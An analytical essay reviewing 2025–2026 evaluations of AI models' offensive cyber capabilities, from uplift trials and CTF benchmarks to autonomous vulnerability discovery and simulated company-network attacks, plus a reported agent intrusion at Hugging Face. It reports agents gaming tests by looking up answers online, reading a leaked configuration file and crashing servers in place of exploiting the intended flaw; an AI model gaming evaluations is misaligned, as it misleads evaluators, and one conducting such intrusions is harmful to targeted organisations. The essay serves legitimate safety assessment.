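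In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) began with evidence of what attackers do, analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The attempts include looking up a CVE, fixing a script and improving a fraudulent email, so the total is not a count of break-ins. A main source was known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini, so the data probably underrepresents attackers who used other models or whom Google did not detect.

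Using these attempts and records of real breaches, they chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, SQL injection and zero-day attacks. They identified the bottlenecks in each, the steps that require the most time, money or skill, and proposed measuring how much a model reduces those requirements compared with humans and non-AI tools. This comparison makes the baseline Rohlf demands part of the risk measure. They liken their method to tracking inflation with a basket of goods. A model that excels at an already easy step changes little, while one that saves months of searching for a zero-day could let many more people carry out the attack.

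Their experiment was more conventional. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF challenges, with at most 30 commands for each, and it solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on skills such as avoiding detection but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Newer models score far higher, but the gap between skills matters because the papers Rohlf reviewed tested almost only exploitation. They also reported solve rates, not savings in hours or dollars, so the cost measure remained a proposal.

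Neither framework accounts for the engineers Rohlf wants to include. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's has no factor for defenders who use the same model as attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues write with defenders in mind, but mostly those who detect and block attacks on running systems, and their score covers only what attackers save.

An assessor could use a paired experiment to weigh AI's help to attackers against its help to defenders. One team of engineers would repair a program before release with an AI model's help, and another would repair an identical copy with its usual tools. Attackers with the model would then target the first copy, and equally skilled attackers without it would target the second. If the attacks on the first copy were less successful, AI would have helped the defenders of that program on balance. Repeating the experiment on software already in use, with realistic delays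 before users install the fixes, would test the part of Rohlf's claim that the National Academies doubt.

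## How laboratory and government tests of 2026 meet the objections

Rohlf does not appear to have reviewed any of the tests below. This section applies his standards to them, and he might disagree with some of the resulting judgements.

None of these tests gives the same model to both attackers and the engineers who fix the software beforehand. But one does compare people with and without AI, which neither of the 2024 papers did.

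### Chatbots for people, then agents alone

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a human uplift study that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted hacking challenges that included three complete attacks, each split into a chain of questions. RAND randomly gave half of the participants access to AI.

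On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

That result does not show that AI gave no help. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and a difference between two groups that small has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. The harder chains are even less informative, because almost nobody finishes them and only a very large uplift would show up.

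The other results are weak evidence that AI helps beginners. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most on the early questions, perhaps by teaching them the basics and keeping them motivated. Safeguards also slowed people down, as half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

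In June 2026 RAND published a retest of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with very different results.

| | Human trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the hacking | People, half of them with AI chatbots | An agent, with researchers dealing with stuck processes |
| Models | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
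| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |
| Cost of running the models | Not compared | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

The models were newer, and an agent was now doing the work that people had done before. A novice with a chatbot has to carry out its advice, notice what went wrong and describe the problem well enough to get better advice, while an agent runs the command, reads the error and tries again. The two results alone don't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would help separate the two effects.

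The retest also differed from the trial in measuring what the agent could do nearly alone, rather than how much AI improved people's results. No novices took part in the retest, but RAND's conclusion that novices could now do the same is reasonable, because the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. Participants without AI in the trial also provide a rough baseline, which makes the retest better evidence of uplift than either 2024 paper offered.

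RAND saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, and treats this as a warning about real systems that are only partly repaired after an attack. It is also a flaw in the test that weakens the time and cost figures, because that run did not start from a clean target and so looked faster and cheaper than it should have.

RAND goes further than its data when it says that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The challenges were passive targets. RAND notes that CTFs leave out AI's help to defenders and also have no defenders to detect and counter an attack. It wants future tests to include such defenders, although such tests would cost much more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

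### Agents that look up the answers

An agent can also score well because someone has published the answers, as Rohlf suspected had happened in the one-day experiment. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the logs of its past tests for such cases and published the results in November 2025. A language model flagged suspicious behaviour, and people then checked each apparent success.

Some of the clearest cases came from Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from past competitions. Many of these challenges have solutions online. GPT-5 got the answer from the internet three times and o3 once. CAISI found no such case among the other models it checked, including GPT-4o and several versions of Claude.

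These numbers are small. GPT-5's three lookups could have affected at most three of the 40 challenges, or 7.5%. CAISI also ran some models more often than others, so the counts can't be read as rates, and it warns that its search may have missed cases. It is more worrying that the two models that succeeded were among the newer and more capable ones. If models get better at searching as they get better at hacking, a rising score on a public test becomes harder to interpret.

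Cutting off the internet does not solve the whole problem. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench answer in a configuration file that the testers had accidentally left within reach. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on a server without using the flaw the task was meant to test. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded one server until it stopped responding, which does not show that the model could exploit the flaw.

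CAISI found that agents look up answers, as Rohlf suspected, but this doesn't establish that GPT-4 did so in 2024. GPT-4o, a later model, had no successful lookups on Cybench. That might be slight evidence against his suspicion, although the agent in the one-day experiment had a web search tool.

Whether a lookup spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to show. CAISI objects when an agent uses information that it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. A web page containing the hidden string is an example, since a criminal attacking a company would not find one. But an agent that searches for a public exploit while attacking a one-day vulnerability has demonstrated a real danger, because a criminal can do the same.

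### Unknown flaws in real software

The surest way to rule out lookup is to have an agent look for flaws that nobody knows about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this with a model that the company initially gave only to selected partners and developers. The researchers put a real program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked an agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to check. Different copies of the agent worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

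Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an outsider crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial request.

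These results answer several of Rohlf's objections. The targets were real, the flaws were new, and the agent had nowhere to look up an answer. The FFmpeg result also provides a partial baseline, because years of heavy fuzzing had missed the flaw. It is only partial because fuzzers may also find flaws that Mythos Preview would miss.

The evidence comparing the model with human experts is weaker. Carlini and colleagues report that the model took hours to write some exploits that professional testers estimated would have taken them weeks, but the testers did not write those exploits themselves. Carlini and colleagues also mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is the kind of uplift that Kang worried about in 2024, but an anecdote about successes doesn't show how many other attempts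 failed.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly warn against using that number, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview's exploits were far more complex than the few-line ones that Rohlf found online in 2024. His doubts of August 2025 concerned exploits written in a single attempt. Mythos Preview could test its work, so its exploits do not directly refute those doubts. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. In an experiment on known Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Those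 exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the browser's script engine without the rest of the browser.

The model also had clear limits. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. The FreeBSD exploit was relatively simple and worked partly because the usual defences did not cover that code. Anthropic's staff also worked with the model on the later stages of two browser attacks.

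Most of the evidence was still secret when Anthropic published its results in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues said they had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of which had not yet been patched. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This is encouraging, but the other reports may be less reliable because Anthropic sends the most severe ones to reviewers first.

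For some of the secret reports, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can later compare with the full document. It promised to release these reports within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. The hash would reveal any later change to a report, but nobody can judge an exploit from it. Readers still have to take most of the results on trust, though Anthropic has a much better reason for secrecy than Fang and colleagues had in 2024, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers immediately.

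Tests designed by other researchers make up for some of this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report Mythos Preview's results on two of them. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and a program checks how far its exploit goes. Mythos Preview was able to run code of its own choosing by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model managed this, on two flaws, using a proprietary set of tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's designers checked the results and transcripts.

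All 41 flaws were already public, so the lookup objection could apply here too, but one case makes lookup less likely as a general explanation. Mythos Preview produced a more reliable exploit than the public ones, using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee says no public information on the technique existed.

The other test, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17%, within a two-hour limit. It captured the hidden string another way in 69 more cases, and counting those would raise the score to 25%. The researchers switched off security defences for this version of the test, so the objection about toy targets applies again. Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of the intended flaws under the same conditions, so the improvement between models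 is real, but the 17% score is not an estimate of success against a properly configured system.

### Simulated company networks

Exploiting one program is only part of an intrusion. To test the rest, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines with weaknesses arranged into a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

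The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access to them. That conclusion is careful and leaves little for Rohlf to correct. The model failed on a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, but a newer version later cleared both ranges, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

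AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The important difference from The Last Ones is that nobody deliberately planted a way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

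OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

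GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so the choice of scoring rule, which greatly affected the 2024 website score, hardly matters here. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that rate would be alarming.

Zero Energy also answers much of the complaint about novelty. Given a goal but no hints, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Rohlf's 2024 description of GPT-4 as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" would be hard to apply to this behaviour.

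Several of the test's conditions favoured the models. AISI disabled their safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, and no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI also switched off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which protects login credentials. The models' goal was to obtain an administrator's credential.

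The testers also misconfigured the router, which let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside, so the result is poor evidence about that first step. The error did not make the whole task easy, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

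Zero Energy differed from a real company in other ways that could have made it easier or harder to attack. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on and which would have changed both the defences and the possible routes in. It also had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems, so many real networks may be easier to attack in those respects. AISI adds that larger budgets, better tools or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

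The tests still lack a baseline for what a skilled human team could have done with ordinary tools in the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only how much the models improved. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A professional team would probably charge far more than $168 for 15 hours of work, so it seems very likely that the models would save attackers some money, though the amount for any particular attacker is unknown.

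The absence of defenders may matter more than anything else on this list. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy's automated protection tested that skill to some extent, but there was nobody to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

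At least one AI-driven attack has faced real defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.
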